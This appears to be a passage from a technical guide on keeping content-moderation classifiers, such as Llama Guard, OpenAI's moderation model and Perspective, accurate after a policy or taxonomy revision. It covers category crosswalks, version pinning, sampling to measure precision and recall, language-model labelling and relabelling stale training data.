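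The service could record how much the verdicts vary on messages that remain contested. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes earlier work that measured a rule's ambiguity as the entropy of verdicts from a panel of AI judges. For yes-or-no verdicts, entropy is zero when all the judges agree and one bit when they split evenly. The service could send the messages with the most evenly split verdicts to the people who wrote the policy. If they can't settle a message, the service could leave it out of the gold set.

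## Taxonomy versions and translation between them

A revision can also change the list of categories that labels refer to. Llama Guard is a family of safety classifiers that Meta publishes for screening AI prompts and answers. The code S9 meant hate in the second generation and means indiscriminate weapons, such as nerve gas, in the third, so a log entry that records only "S9" could refer to either category.

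A taxonomy version is a fixed list of categories with their names, codes and definitions. If any of these changes, the list needs a new version number, even if the edit looks cosmetic.

### What to store with each label

Each label should include the policy version, the taxonomy version, the labelling instructions, the date, the labeller and a short rationale. The policy and the taxonomy need separate fields because a company can revise one without the other. For example, the chat service changed its policy but not its categories when it exempted fiction. It could also renumber the categories without changing the policy.

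The annotation instructions matter because they may differ from the published definitions. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the toxicity-scoring service Perspective API, publicly defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the annotation scheme required only one of these two conditions. A rude joke unlikely to drive anyone away therefore counted as toxic under the annotation scheme but not under the public definition.

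Meta also gives two sets of definitions for Llama Guard 2. Under "Sexual Content", the model card mentions only erotica, while the Llama Guard 2 page of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* adds depictions of nude adults. Under "Specialized Advice", only the model card includes claims that dangerous activities are safe. A label such as "Llama Guard 2, Sexual Content" is therefore ambiguous even though it gives both the model version and the category.

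A label's date helps the service find labels affected by a temporary mistake, such as those made during the three years when Facebook's reviewers lacked the Öcalan guidance. It can't replace a version number, because reviewers may keep applying an old policy long after a revision. The labeller field should name a person, a team or an exact model version, so that the service can find every label a faulty labeller produced. A rationale such as "threatens a named neighbour" may let someone move a message into a new "threats" category without rereading it.

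### Which changes software can apply

A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy version to those of another. It should also record how each category changed, because this determines whether software can update the stored labels. The examples below come from Llama Guard and from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), a technical report on its gpt-oss-safeguard models. The report combines four categories into one called "hate (aggregate)".

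| Change | Example | What to do with stored labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Violent Crimes, Llama Guard 2 to 3 | Copy them |
| Renamed or renumbered | Hate, from S9 to S10, Llama Guard 2 to 3 | Replace the name or code |
| Merged | Hate, threatening hate, threatening harassment and extremist propaganda into "hate (aggregate)" | Replace all four names with the new one |
| Split | Violence and Hate into Violent Crimes and Hate, Llama Guard 1 to 2 | Read the items in the old category again |
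| Narrowed | Regulated substances to drug crimes, Llama Guard 1 to 2 | Read the items in the old category again |
| New | Defamation, added in Llama Guard 3 | Search the items outside the category |
| Dropped | Code Interpreter Abuse, when moving from the 8B to the 1B model of Llama Guard 3 | Delete the category and work out the verdict again |

Software can merge old labels but can't split them again, because "hate (aggregate)" doesn't show which of the four categories an item came from. A company that merges categories should keep the original labels too. Software can also update old labels when a category is dropped, but only if annotators recorded every violation they saw and not just the first.

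Merging scores is harder than merging labels. In 2022, Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's moderation model with Perspective, which has different categories. For Perspective's "sexual" score, they used the highest of its scores for sexually explicit content, profanity and flirtation. This counts a swear word with no sexual meaning as sexual content. Taking the maximum can also increase false alarms. If two categories each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, the merged category will flag between 1% and 2% of them at the same threshold.

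### A crosswalk for Llama Guard

Llama Guard 1 had six categories, which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists with the codes O1 to O6. Llama Guard 2 replaced them with 11 categories based on a taxonomy from MLCommons, a non-profit that maintains AI benchmarks. The 8B model of Llama Guard 3 has 14, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, and Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* lists the same 14 codes. Comparing the definitions gives this crosswalk:

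| Category | Nearest match in Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 (8B) and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | Parts of O1 Violence and Hate, O3 Criminal Planning and O4 Guns and Illegal Weapons | S1 | S1 |
| Non-Violent Crimes | Parts of O3, O4 and O5 Regulated or Controlled Substances | S2 | S2 |
| Sex-Related Crimes | Parts of O1 and O3 | S3 | S3 |
| Child Sexual Exploitation | Parts of O2 Sexual Content and O3 | S4 | S4 |
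| Defamation | None | None | S5 |
| Specialized Advice | None | S5 | S6 |
| Privacy | None | S6 | S7 |
| Intellectual Property | None | S7 | S8 |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | Part of O4 | S8 | S9 |
| Hate | Part of O1 | S9 | S10 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | O6 Self-Harm, with changes | S10 | S11 |
| Sexual Content | Most of O2 | S11 | S12 |
| Elections | None | None | S13 |
| Code Interpreter Abuse | None | None | S14 |

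None of Llama Guard 1's six categories can be converted automatically to Llama Guard 2's taxonomy. Criminal Planning, for example, included both kidnapping, which became a Violent Crime, and theft, which became a Non-Violent Crime. Some verdicts also change. Llama Guard 1's policy forbade encouraging people to consume alcohol or tobacco, but Llama Guard 2's covers only drug crimes, so advice to try a red wine is probably acceptable under the new policy. Meta relabeled the old training set under the 11 new categories instead of relying on a crosswalk.

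Moving from Llama Guard 2 to 3 is much easier. The model cards define all 11 Llama Guard 2 categories in the same words, so their labels can carry over, and Meta reused its English data and collected more for the new categories. But inserting Defamation at S5 raised the number of every later category by one. Suppose the chat service shows a helpline number whenever Llama Guard 2 returns S10, for self-harm. If the service upgrades without changing its rules, it will show the helpline to people who post hateful messages, and people who write about suicide will get whatever response the service had set up for sexual content.

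Matching on names would avoid this mistake but cause others, because Meta's prompt pages shorten some names, such as "Suicide & Self-Harm" to "Self-Harm". It is safer to give each category a permanent internal identifier and never reuse it. The model generation isn't a reliable identifier for the taxonomy either, since Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* describes a smaller model of the same generation that has 13 categories.

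A classifier may also handle a listed category poorly. Meta left elections and defamation out of Llama Guard 2 because judging them requires up-to-date facts. It added both to Llama Guard 3, but in the model card it still recommends more complex systems for services that are highly sensitive to these risks.

According to Meta's documentation, Llama Guard users can customise the category descriptions in the prompt. Doing so creates their own version of the taxonomy, which they should number. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the options more narrowly, saying that users can exempt a category but that structural changes require retraining.

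### How OpenAI's categories changed

OpenAI's 2022 model predicted eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and separate categories for sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence. Customers did not yet have access to the harassment category because OpenAI was still improving it, so their logs from that period contain no harassment scores. An analyst who treats the missing scores as an absence of harassment will see an apparent sudden rise when the category is added.

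Hartmann and colleagues report that the moderation service had 13 categories by 2026. OpenAI has also divided some subjects more finely when testing its own models. The 2025 technical report gives separate results for "self-harm/intent" and "self-harm/instructions", whereas the 2022 taxonomy had only "self-harm". A stored "self-harm" label doesn't show whether the writer expressed an intention or asked for a method.

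If a customer's software blocks anything that OpenAI flags in any category, it will start blocking new kinds of content as soon as OpenAI adds categories for it. Existing categories can change too, so customers should heed OpenAI's warning about recalibration. To recalibrate, the customer can run labelled messages through the new model and choose a threshold for each category that gives acceptable error rates under its own policy. This is possible only if the customer kept the messages as well as the scores.

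### How much a mismatch matters

Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's model with Perspective using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's model scored 0.7968 for hate and Perspective scored 0.6914. On Jigsaw's data, Perspective scored 0.9769 for toxicity and OpenAI's model scored 0.9304. Each classifier outscored the other on data labelled under its own taxonomy, although the toxicity result is approximate because OpenAI had no toxicity category and substituted its harassment score.

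The one exception was Jigsaw's "identity hate" labels, on which OpenAI's model also won, by 0.6890 to 0.6644. Its training data included half of Jigsaw's training set, which may have helped. It also beat Perspective on two hate-speech datasets from other sources, by about 0.05 and 0.03, so it was probably the better hate classifier in general. Its lead on OpenAI's own labels was larger, at 0.105, which suggests that the matching taxonomy also helped. This comparison is rough, because scores on this measure also depend on how common violations are in each dataset.

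Meta reports a larger gap between generations. On a test set with the new 11-category labels, Llama Guard 1 had an F1 score of 0.665 and Llama Guard 2 scored 0.915. The older model raised fewer false alarms, so its low score came from missed violations. Meta attributes this to the expansion from six categories to 11, though Llama Guard 2 also had a newer underlying model.

A missing category can also cause false alarms. Llama Guard 2 had no category for code-interpreter abuse, meaning attempts to misuse a tool that runs code for an AI model. When Meta tested it on requests involving such tools, it wrongly flagged 67% of the harmless ones, compared with 12.5% for Llama Guard 3, which had the category. Llama Guard 3 was also trained on examples of tool use, so the extra category may not be the main reason for the improvement.

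Meta's experiment with Llama Guard 2 gives the clearest evidence that a classifier can score poorly on a dataset because it learned a different policy. BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, sets a lower bar for calling something unsafe than Llama Guard 2's policy does. On its test set, Llama Guard 2 scored an F1 of 0.736, while MDJudge, a classifier whose training data included BeaverTails, scored 0.849. After Meta trained Llama Guard 2 on BeaverTails too, its F1 rose to 0.852 and its false positive rate rose from 5.9% to 10.1%. Unfamiliar subject matter is unlikely to explain the original gap, because Meta's data and BeaverTails both started from prompts in the same Anthropic dataset. The model could make the distinctions that BeaverTails required but had learned a higher threshold for calling something unsafe.

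OpenAI's 2025 test on its 2022 dataset is weaker evidence. OpenAI had to adapt one policy for the test, which shows that the old labels no longer fully matched its rules. The technical report doesn't identify the policy or give a score without the adaptation, so we can't tell from it how large the mismatch was.

### When an outside classifier changes

A vendor may change a classifier's taxonomy without its customers requesting it. Lakera, which sells AI security filters, announced in *Content Moderation Improvements* (2024) that its "Sexual" category now included educational materials and that "Hate" now covered harassment beyond protected groups, though both categories kept their names. A health-education site that blocked everything in the "Sexual" category would have started blocking its own lessons unless someone read the changelog and adjusted the rule.

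Perspective's users often had no changelog. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 text fragments for testing whether language models produce toxic text. Perspective had first scored the fragments before September 2020. By February 2023, the number that scored above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives 49%.

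The changes also affected published comparisons. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, added models over time and kept the toxicity results from when it first tested each one. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs from 37 models in April 2023, only about six months after HELM began, 24 models changed rank on the benchmark's main toxicity measure, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place.

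Many of the new scores were better. A sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and a question about developing an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Some obscene fragments scored higher, including one that rose from 0.11 to 0.89. The later model seems to have applied Jigsaw's idea of toxicity more accurately, and the idea itself may not have changed. A user couldn't have restored the old results by lowering the threshold, because the order of the scores had changed.

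Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers can compare replacements with it. Anyone who needs its score for other text has to request it before the shutdown.

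### Pinning a version or taking updates

Pinning means using one fixed version of a classifier until the customer chooses to change it. It keeps thresholds valid and results comparable, and it gives the customer time to test a new version before relying on it, but it also preserves old mistakes. A service that had pinned the 2020 version of Perspective would have kept treating the football club as toxic, and it would have missed more abuse as users invented new slurs and coded insults.

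Pinning a version is still the better default for a service that blocks content automatically, provided someone is assigned to test each new version. An update can change thousands of decisions overnight, and the service should find those changes before they affect users. A researcher who needs comparable results over several years has an even stronger reason to pin. Automatic updates make more sense when people review every flag and the main danger is missing new kinds of abuse.

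Not every vendor lets customers choose a model version. Perspective's users couldn't call earlier versions, and Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI's moderation service for offering only a "latest" label, since the model behind it can change. Models with downloadable weights, like Llama Guard, are easier to pin because the customer can keep the file. The customer also needs to save the prompt containing the category definitions, since editing it can change the results even with the same weights.

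Where pinning isn't possible, a service can still detect changes. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. The chat service could do the same every week with 2,000 stored messages, including many that score close to its thresholds, where even a small shift would change the decision. Since the messages stay the same, a clear shift in their scores means the vendor has changed something. To tell whether the change is an improvement, the service needs labels for those messages under its own current policy.

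## Measuring the gap between the classifier and the new policy

The chat service's dashboards look normal on the first day of the new policy. The table compares the old classifier's daily results under the two policies, assuming it catches 90% of each kind of graphic violence, including fiction and news.

| Daily figure | Judged by the old policy | Judged by the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10,000 | 7,000 |
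| Violations blocked | 9,000 | 6,300 |
| Violations passed | 1,000 | 700 |
| Permitted messages blocked | 1,000 | 3,700 |
| Permitted messages passed | 989,000 | 989,300 |
| Block rate | 1% | 1% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 99.80% | 99.56% |
| Precision | 90% | 63% |

Only precision shows that more than a third of the blocks are now wrong. The block rate can't reveal the problem because it counts blocks whether or not they are correct. Recall stays at 90% because the classifier was also catching 90% of the 3,000 messages that are no longer violations under the revised policy. Accuracy barely changes because almost all of the classifier's correct decisions are harmless messages that it passes under either policy.

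A very poor filter can still have high accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, simulated a filter on 1.7 million comments that removed any comment containing at least one of ten keywords. It caught 33% of the toxic comments, and 58% of what it removed was toxic, but its accuracy was nearly 95%. Since only 5.9% of the comments were toxic, a filter that removed nothing would have been about 94% accurate.

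The choice of denominator has a similar effect in company reports. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that Meta's mistaken removals were less than 0.1% of everything people posted and about 10% of everything Meta removed.

Many platforms also track prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks the rules. In the chat service, prevalence among the messages the classifier passes falls from 0.10% to 0.07% on the day of the revision. A team that watched only prevalence would report a 30% improvement even though its classifier had got worse.

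A revision that widens the policy can lower recall rather than precision. If the service had instead banned 2,000 more messages a day, and the classifier caught none of them, precision would have stayed at 90% and recall would have fallen to 75%. A drop in recall is harder to detect, because measuring recall requires finding violations that the classifier missed.

### A bound on the new error rate

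The service can estimate how bad things are before it labels any new messages. Let e be the classifier's error rate under the old policy and d the flipped share, both measured on the same traffic. Since a flip turns right decisions into wrong ones and vice versa, a decision is wrong under the new policy if it was wrong under the old one or the correct label flipped, but not both. Writing b for the share of messages where both are true,

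e_new = d + e − 2b

Since b can't be less than zero or more than the smaller of d and e,

|d − e| ≤ e_new ≤ d + e

For the chat service, d is 0.3% and e is 0.2%, so the new error rate must be between 0.1% and 0.5%. The classifier used to miss 300 of the flipped messages, so b is 0.03% and the new error rate is 0.44%.

The bound is more useful for the blocked messages alone. Of these, 10% were mistakes under the old policy and 27% have flipped, so between 17% and 37% are mistakes now. For a narrowing revision, the share is always at the upper end because a message that the classifier wrongly blocked was already permitted and can't flip. The new precision is therefore the old precision minus the flipped share of blocked messages, or 90% − 27% = 63%.

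The value of d also has to come from live traffic. The chat service's gold set would give 6%, which is 20 times too high and would make the range meaningless.

### Three samples

To measure the gap directly, the service should draw separate samples of blocked messages, passed messages and messages whose labels have probably flipped. A single random sample would waste most of the work, because 400 random messages would include only about four blocked messages and one with a flipped label.

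A random sample of 400 blocked messages is enough to estimate precision. If 252 of them break the new policy, the estimate is 63%, plus or minus about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Sampling from all traffic instead would require labelling about 40,000 messages to get 400 blocked ones.

Reviewers should label every message under the new policy without seeing the old label, the classifier's score or its decision. A reviewer who knows that the classifier blocked a message may look for a reason to agree. Mixing the three samples in one queue helps, because reviewers then can't guess the classifier's decision from the queue.

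Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a similar procedure for the blocked sample. Meta samples content it has acted against, has people relabel it, and reports a 95% range. Because reviewers make mistakes, Meta may give an item to two people and use a third to settle any disagreement.

Each policy category needs its own estimate. On a platform where violence accounts for 5% of removals, a fall in that category's precision from 90% to 63% would lower overall precision by only 1.35 percentage points. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives average precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. A serious problem under one recently revised rule could easily go unnoticed in those averages.

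Averaging over time also hides problems. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period, although the rate of mistakes was otherwise consistent that quarter. The chat service should therefore sample messages from the days just after the revision instead of waiting for a quarterly figure.

The sample of probable flips shows whether the classifier is still enforcing the abandoned rule. A keyword search or a language model can search both blocked and passed traffic for violent messages that look like fiction or news. Suppose reviewers confirm 200 flipped items among the candidates, and the classifier blocked 180 of them. Its error rate on these items is 90%, give or take about 4 points, and should fall after a repair. This rate does not measure errors in ordinary traffic, and it covers only the kinds of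 flipped items that the search can find.

### Looking for missed violations

The passed sample needs more labels because only 700 of the 990,000 passed messages break the new policy. A random sample of 400 would probably contain none of them, and estimating their number to within 20% would take about 136,000 labels. Other categories can be even rarer. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, and threatening hate in 0.017%.

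Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, which concentrates the labelling where violations are likely. A classifier scores all the visible content, and the team sorts it by score into bins of equal size. People label a small pilot sample from each bin, then label more content, mostly from the bins where the pilot labels vary most. To estimate the overall violation rate, the team weights each bin's result by the bin's share of the content. In tests on six Reddit communities, this method needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling.

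The method works even with an outdated classifier. Because people assign the final labels, a poor score doesn't bias the estimate, but people must label more messages to make it equally precise. The chat service can therefore use its old classifier to sort the messages, although this may not reduce the labeling needed after a revision that widens the policy if newly forbidden messages score no higher than harmless ones.

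Even with a good score, violations among the lowest-scoring messages are hard to estimate. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring passed messages contain 500 of the 700 missed violations, and the other 980,000 contain 200. Labelling 1,000 messages from the first group should turn up about 50 violations, enough for a rough estimate. Labelling 3,000 from the second group may well turn up none, in which case that group could still contain as many as 980. If the other figures are treated as exact, recall could be anywhere from 81% to 93%.

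Meta has the same difficulty with rare violations such as terrorist propaganda. It says it often finds too few examples to estimate their prevalence precisely, so it gives only an upper limit. The chat service could similarly report that recall is at least 81%.

### Auditing labels by category

The samples so far test the classifier, but the service also needs to know whether its training labels follow the new policy. Markov and colleagues, OpenAI's 2022 moderation team, audited their annotators' labels and also found it difficult that harmful items are rare. The rate of agreement between annotators and auditors was a poor measure of label quality, because both agree on the huge number of harmless items. Auditing randomly chosen items was inefficient for the same reason.

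Instead, for each category they randomly chose 10 items that annotators had labelled as violating and 10 that the model gave a more than 50% chance of violating. The first group exposes items that annotators wrongly labelled as violations, and the second gives some idea of how many violations they missed. The team calculated the annotators' F1 score for each category, treating the auditors' labels as correct. This showed which categories annotators labelled poorly, so the team could retrain them on those.

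This would be a quick first check after a revision, provided the auditors apply the new policy. A quarter of the chat service's violence labels are stale, so a sample of ten would include at least one stale label about 94% of the time. But ten labels are too few to estimate how widespread the problem is. If three are stale, the true share could be from about 7% to 65%.

After a revision that forbids more content, the old model may give newly forbidden items a probability well below 50%, so the second group would miss them and the auditors would never see them. A team could replace the ten items in this group with ones found by searching for the newly forbidden subject.

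Markov and colleagues also looked for labelling mistakes throughout the training set. They periodically split it in two, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. They flagged items where the model's prediction differed from the stored label. They then audited a random sample of the flagged items, and if more than 30% were mislabelled, they had all the flagged items labelled again.

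This should work well for scattered mistakes but badly for a policy change. Violent fiction is labeled as violating in both halves of the chat service's training set, so both models would learn the old rule and their predictions would match the outdated labels. A low number of flags would mean that the labels are consistent, but they could still be out of date.

### Rebuilding the gold set

Relabelling the gold set under the new policy corrects its labels, but the set may still contain too few items that the revision affects. The chat service's gold set has 30 items of graphic fiction or news. If the old classifier blocks 27 of them, its true block rate on such content could be anywhere from about 74% to 98%. The set also needs permitted items that a careless repair might cause the classifier to block, and difficult items near the new boundary, such as a real threat presented as a story.

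Pinterest automates the choice of items to add to its gold set. Tian and colleagues train a model to predict from an item's image features whether it is already in the set, then favour items with low predictions for expert labelling because these are unlike the items already there. They also sort images into 256 groups by meaning and count how many the gold set covers.

This fills gaps in subject matter, but a revision can change the rule for a subject that the set already covers well. A film still and a news photograph of the same kind of injury might look so similar that the system selects only one. After a revision, a team should therefore choose some items by the facts the new rule depends on, in this case whether an image is fiction or news.

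Some labels may also change during relabelling because experts disagree, rather than because the policy changed. To measure this disagreement, the service could have experts relabel 100 of the items under the old policy without seeing the earlier answers. If 4% of those labels change, a change of about 4% under the new policy is not evidence that the policy flipped any labels.

A gold set is useful for comparing two classifiers or testing a reviewer, but not for estimating how often either makes mistakes in live traffic, because it contains far more violations and difficult items than live traffic does. Tian and colleagues measure how far the mix of items differs from production and accept the difference in order to cover rare cases. Estimating error rates in live traffic requires a random sample, or one whose selection probabilities are known.

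### Daily measurement with a language model

Human labelling is too slow to repeat every day on samples large enough to catch rare violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label them instead. The system has run daily for over a year and estimates the share of views that go to violating content.

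Each day, it gives every item a weight based on its number of views C and a risk score s from Pinterest's existing safety models:

w = C × (s + ε)

The small constant ε ensures that even items with very low scores can be chosen. The probability p of drawing an item is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. A language model then reads the policy and labels each sampled item, with Y = 1 for violating and 0 for permitted. The estimate divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection:

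prevalence = Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p)

If two items have equal views and risk scores of 0.8 and 0.1, the first is about eight times as likely to enter the sample, so it counts about one eighth as much when it does. The scores therefore affect which items the model labels but don't bias the estimate. In three policy areas, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

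In a simulation with an increasingly unreliable risk score, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but its confidence interval grew up to 63% wider. This is encouraging for a team whose only scores come from an outdated classifier, but even the worst simulated score still tended to be higher for violations. After a revision that forbids more content, the newly forbidden items might have very low scores. The sample would then rarely include them, and a single one could greatly change the day's estimate.

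Pinterest checks the language model against human judgment. Before a new measurement goes live, the model must perform well enough on an expert-labelled gold set and produce prevalence estimates close to those from majority votes of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people label a random part of each day's sample. When an estimate jumps, the model labels the same items again, and experts check the violations that contributed most to the jump.

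These checks matter because models differ widely. Dobi and colleagues tested models in two policy areas. In one area, individual models' recall ranged from 14 points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it. In both areas, a majority vote of three model labels came within 2 points of the human reviewer's F1 score.

When a policy revision forbids more content, measured prevalence rises. Google's *Transparency Report* says that YouTube's version of this measure will rise if the platform's guidelines expand to forbid a new type of content. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* adds that the figure may rise temporarily after a policy update while the company's systems learn to catch the newly forbidden videos.

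A team can separate these effects by relabelling samples from before the revision under the new policy. Dobi and colleagues do this periodically to keep figures comparable. For the chat service, relabelling last month's passed messages would show that prevalence under the new policy was just as low then, and that the apparent improvement came from the change in definition.

Changes in how reviewers work can have the same effect. Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because of better reviewer training and new review procedures. A company that retrains its reviewers while revising a policy will need the old samples to tell the two effects apart.

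### Errors in the model's labels

A language model's false alarms can overwhelm a measurement of something rare. Let θ be the true prevalence, r the share of violations that the model recognises, and f the share of permitted items that it wrongly labels as violating. The measured prevalence is then

θ_measured = rθ + f(1 − θ)

When the true prevalence is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of just 0.1% means that about half of the violations the model reports are mistakes.

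Suppose the chat service uses a model with r = 90% and f = 0.5% to estimate the share of all messages that break the new policy. The true share is 0.7%, but the estimate would be 1.13%. The true share under the old policy was 1%, so the service would conclude that violations had increased, even though the revision removed 30% of them.

If the service knows r and f, it can correct the result with a standard formula:

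θ = (θ_measured − f) / (r − f)

This gives 0.7% again, but f is hard to measure precisely. To estimate it to within 0.1 points, people would have to check about 19,000 permitted messages. Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected figure and apply the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's labels drift too far from human ones. They estimate r and f from items drawn with the same sampling method, because a model may make more mistakes on risky or widely viewed content than on a convenient test set.

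The formula assumes that mistakes are spread evenly, but after a revision they may be concentrated on the flipped items. If the language model fails to recognise half of the 2,700 blocked fiction and news messages as exempt, it will label 1,350 of them violations. Measured precision would then be 76.5% instead of 63%, making the classifier look much better than it is. A model that keeps applying the old rule even when its prompt contains the new one would cause the same error.

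The chat service should therefore have people label its 400 blocked messages and most of its probable flips, and use a language model mainly for the much larger passed sample. This requires several hundred human labels, concentrated where the revision matters most.

### What appeals can add

Appeals arrive every day and are easy to sample, but they can't be used to estimate precision, as Davy explains in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was blocking more permitted content, but it doesn't show how much more, because many people with a good case never appeal, and some groups are much less likely to appeal than others.

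Figures from the AI company Anthropic leave the same uncertainty. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%.

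More of the bans may have been wrong, or the people deciding appeals may have become more lenient. Successful appeals amount to 0.4% of the bans in 2026, but this doesn't show how many bans were wrong, because about 96% were not appealed.

Appeals are still useful as a warning. If appeals in one category start succeeding more often soon after a policy revision, that is a good reason to label a random sample of that category's blocks straight away. A steady success rate is much weaker evidence that the classifier fits the new policy, because the people deciding the appeals may be applying the old policy too.

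## Relabelling and retraining

The chat service's 1,000 stale labels make up 2.5% of its training set. Random mistakes at that rate usually do a classifier little harm, but stale labels all give the same wrong answer about the same kinds of message.

### Why stale labels do so much damage

Take any kind of message g that the classifier can recognise, such as graphic fiction. Training moves its score towards the share of those messages that annotators labelled as violating:

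score(g) ≈ ("violating" labels in g) / (all labels in g)

If annotators had applied the new policy but made 1,000 random mistakes across the 40,000 messages, about 2.5% of the graphic fiction would have the wrong label. The classifier would give such messages a score near 0.025 and let them through. But the annotators applied the old policy and labelled all the graphic fiction as violating, so its score is close to 1. More data averages out random mistakes, but it doesn't correct these stale labels, because they are all wrong in the same way. Ten times as much data from the same annotators would contain 10,000 stale labels, and the score would still be close to 1.

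Correcting only some of the labels can leave part of the old rule in place. Suppose reviewers fix 600 of the 1,000. If the other 400 are spread evenly, graphic fiction and news will score about 0.4, which is below the level at which the service acts. But reviewers will probably find the obvious stories and miss the role-play. All the role-play would then retain its "violating" labels, and the classifier would keep blocking it.

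A phrase can mislead a classifier even when not all the training examples containing it have the same label. Markov and colleagues noticed that their model could classify the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, and they suspected the reason was that 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. As far as we know, those labels were all correct, so a group of wrong labels could easily have the same effect.

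### What to do with each label

The service has four options for each stored label.

| Option | When to use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The revision can't have changed the label | None, if the comparison of the two policies was right |
| Convert by rule | Stored facts or a crosswalk determine the new label | One wrong rule mislabels a whole group |
| Relabel | The new policy depends on something nobody recorded | Reviewers' time |
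| Drop | Reviewers can't agree on the correct label | The training set loses its hardest cases |

The chat service can keep 36,000 labels and has to relabel most of the other 4,000.

Deleting labels may take less work than correcting them, but it can leave the classifier applying the old rule. If the service deletes all 4,000 violence labels, the classifier has no examples of violence to learn from. If software flags 850 of the stale labels and the service deletes those messages without reading them, the remaining 150 become the only graphic fiction and news in the training set. All 150 are labelled "violating", so the classifier still scores such messages close to 1.

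Even if the service found and deleted all 1,000 messages with outdated labels, the only graphic violence left in the training set would be in messages labelled as violating. The classifier could not learn from those examples to treat a battle scene differently. The service needs to keep the 1,000 messages in the training set with "permitted" labels, because they show where the new boundary is. A reviewer who finds that a message's label is outdated usually also knows the correct label, so deleting the message saves no review work.

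The service should also keep the unrepaired classifier's logged verdicts out of the training set, because a month of them would far outnumber the 1,000 labels it has just corrected.

### What relabelling costs

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes expert labelling at Meta. The people who write a policy first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Training expert reviewers to match it takes a couple of months, and the reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week. Many labels need several rounds of feedback and correction, and each round adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

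At 300 labels a week, one pass through the chat service's 4,000 violence labels would take about 13 reviewer-weeks. That assumes the rate is for one person, which the paper doesn't make clear. Reviewers who already know the old policy should need less than two months of training, since they only have to learn the exemptions.

With one reviewer, the old classifier would wrongly block about 250,000 fiction and news messages during the work. Four reviewers would cut that to about 63,000 for the same number of paid hours. A faster stopgap is to give a language model retrieved examples. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* that this let Google's advertising business enforce its policies against new violation patterns within days.

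Quality checks add to the labelling work. At Xiaohongshu, Lu and colleagues had 20 moderators label their 50,000 posts in five rounds. In each round, a random 10% went through double-blind review, and the moderators had to redo the work unless agreement was above 95%. For the chat service, a 10% check would add 400 labels, or a little over one reviewer-week.

A 95% target for overall agreement can hide disagreement about the exemptions, though. Three quarters of the 4,000 messages are real violence, which reviewers should find easy to label. If they agree on all of those, they can disagree on one in five of the fiction and news messages and still reach 95%. The service should separately measure agreement on messages that might be exempt.

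### Choosing which items to label

Reviewers can save time by labelling one item and copying the label to similar items. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024) removed duplicate ads, grouped the rest into clusters and had a language model review one ad from each cluster. Software then copied the verdict to the other ads in the cluster. This is safe for near-identical messages but riskier for those that merely have similar content, because a news report of a stabbing and a threat to stab someone could end up in the same cluster. Copying one verdict to both would create a new group of consistently wrong labels.

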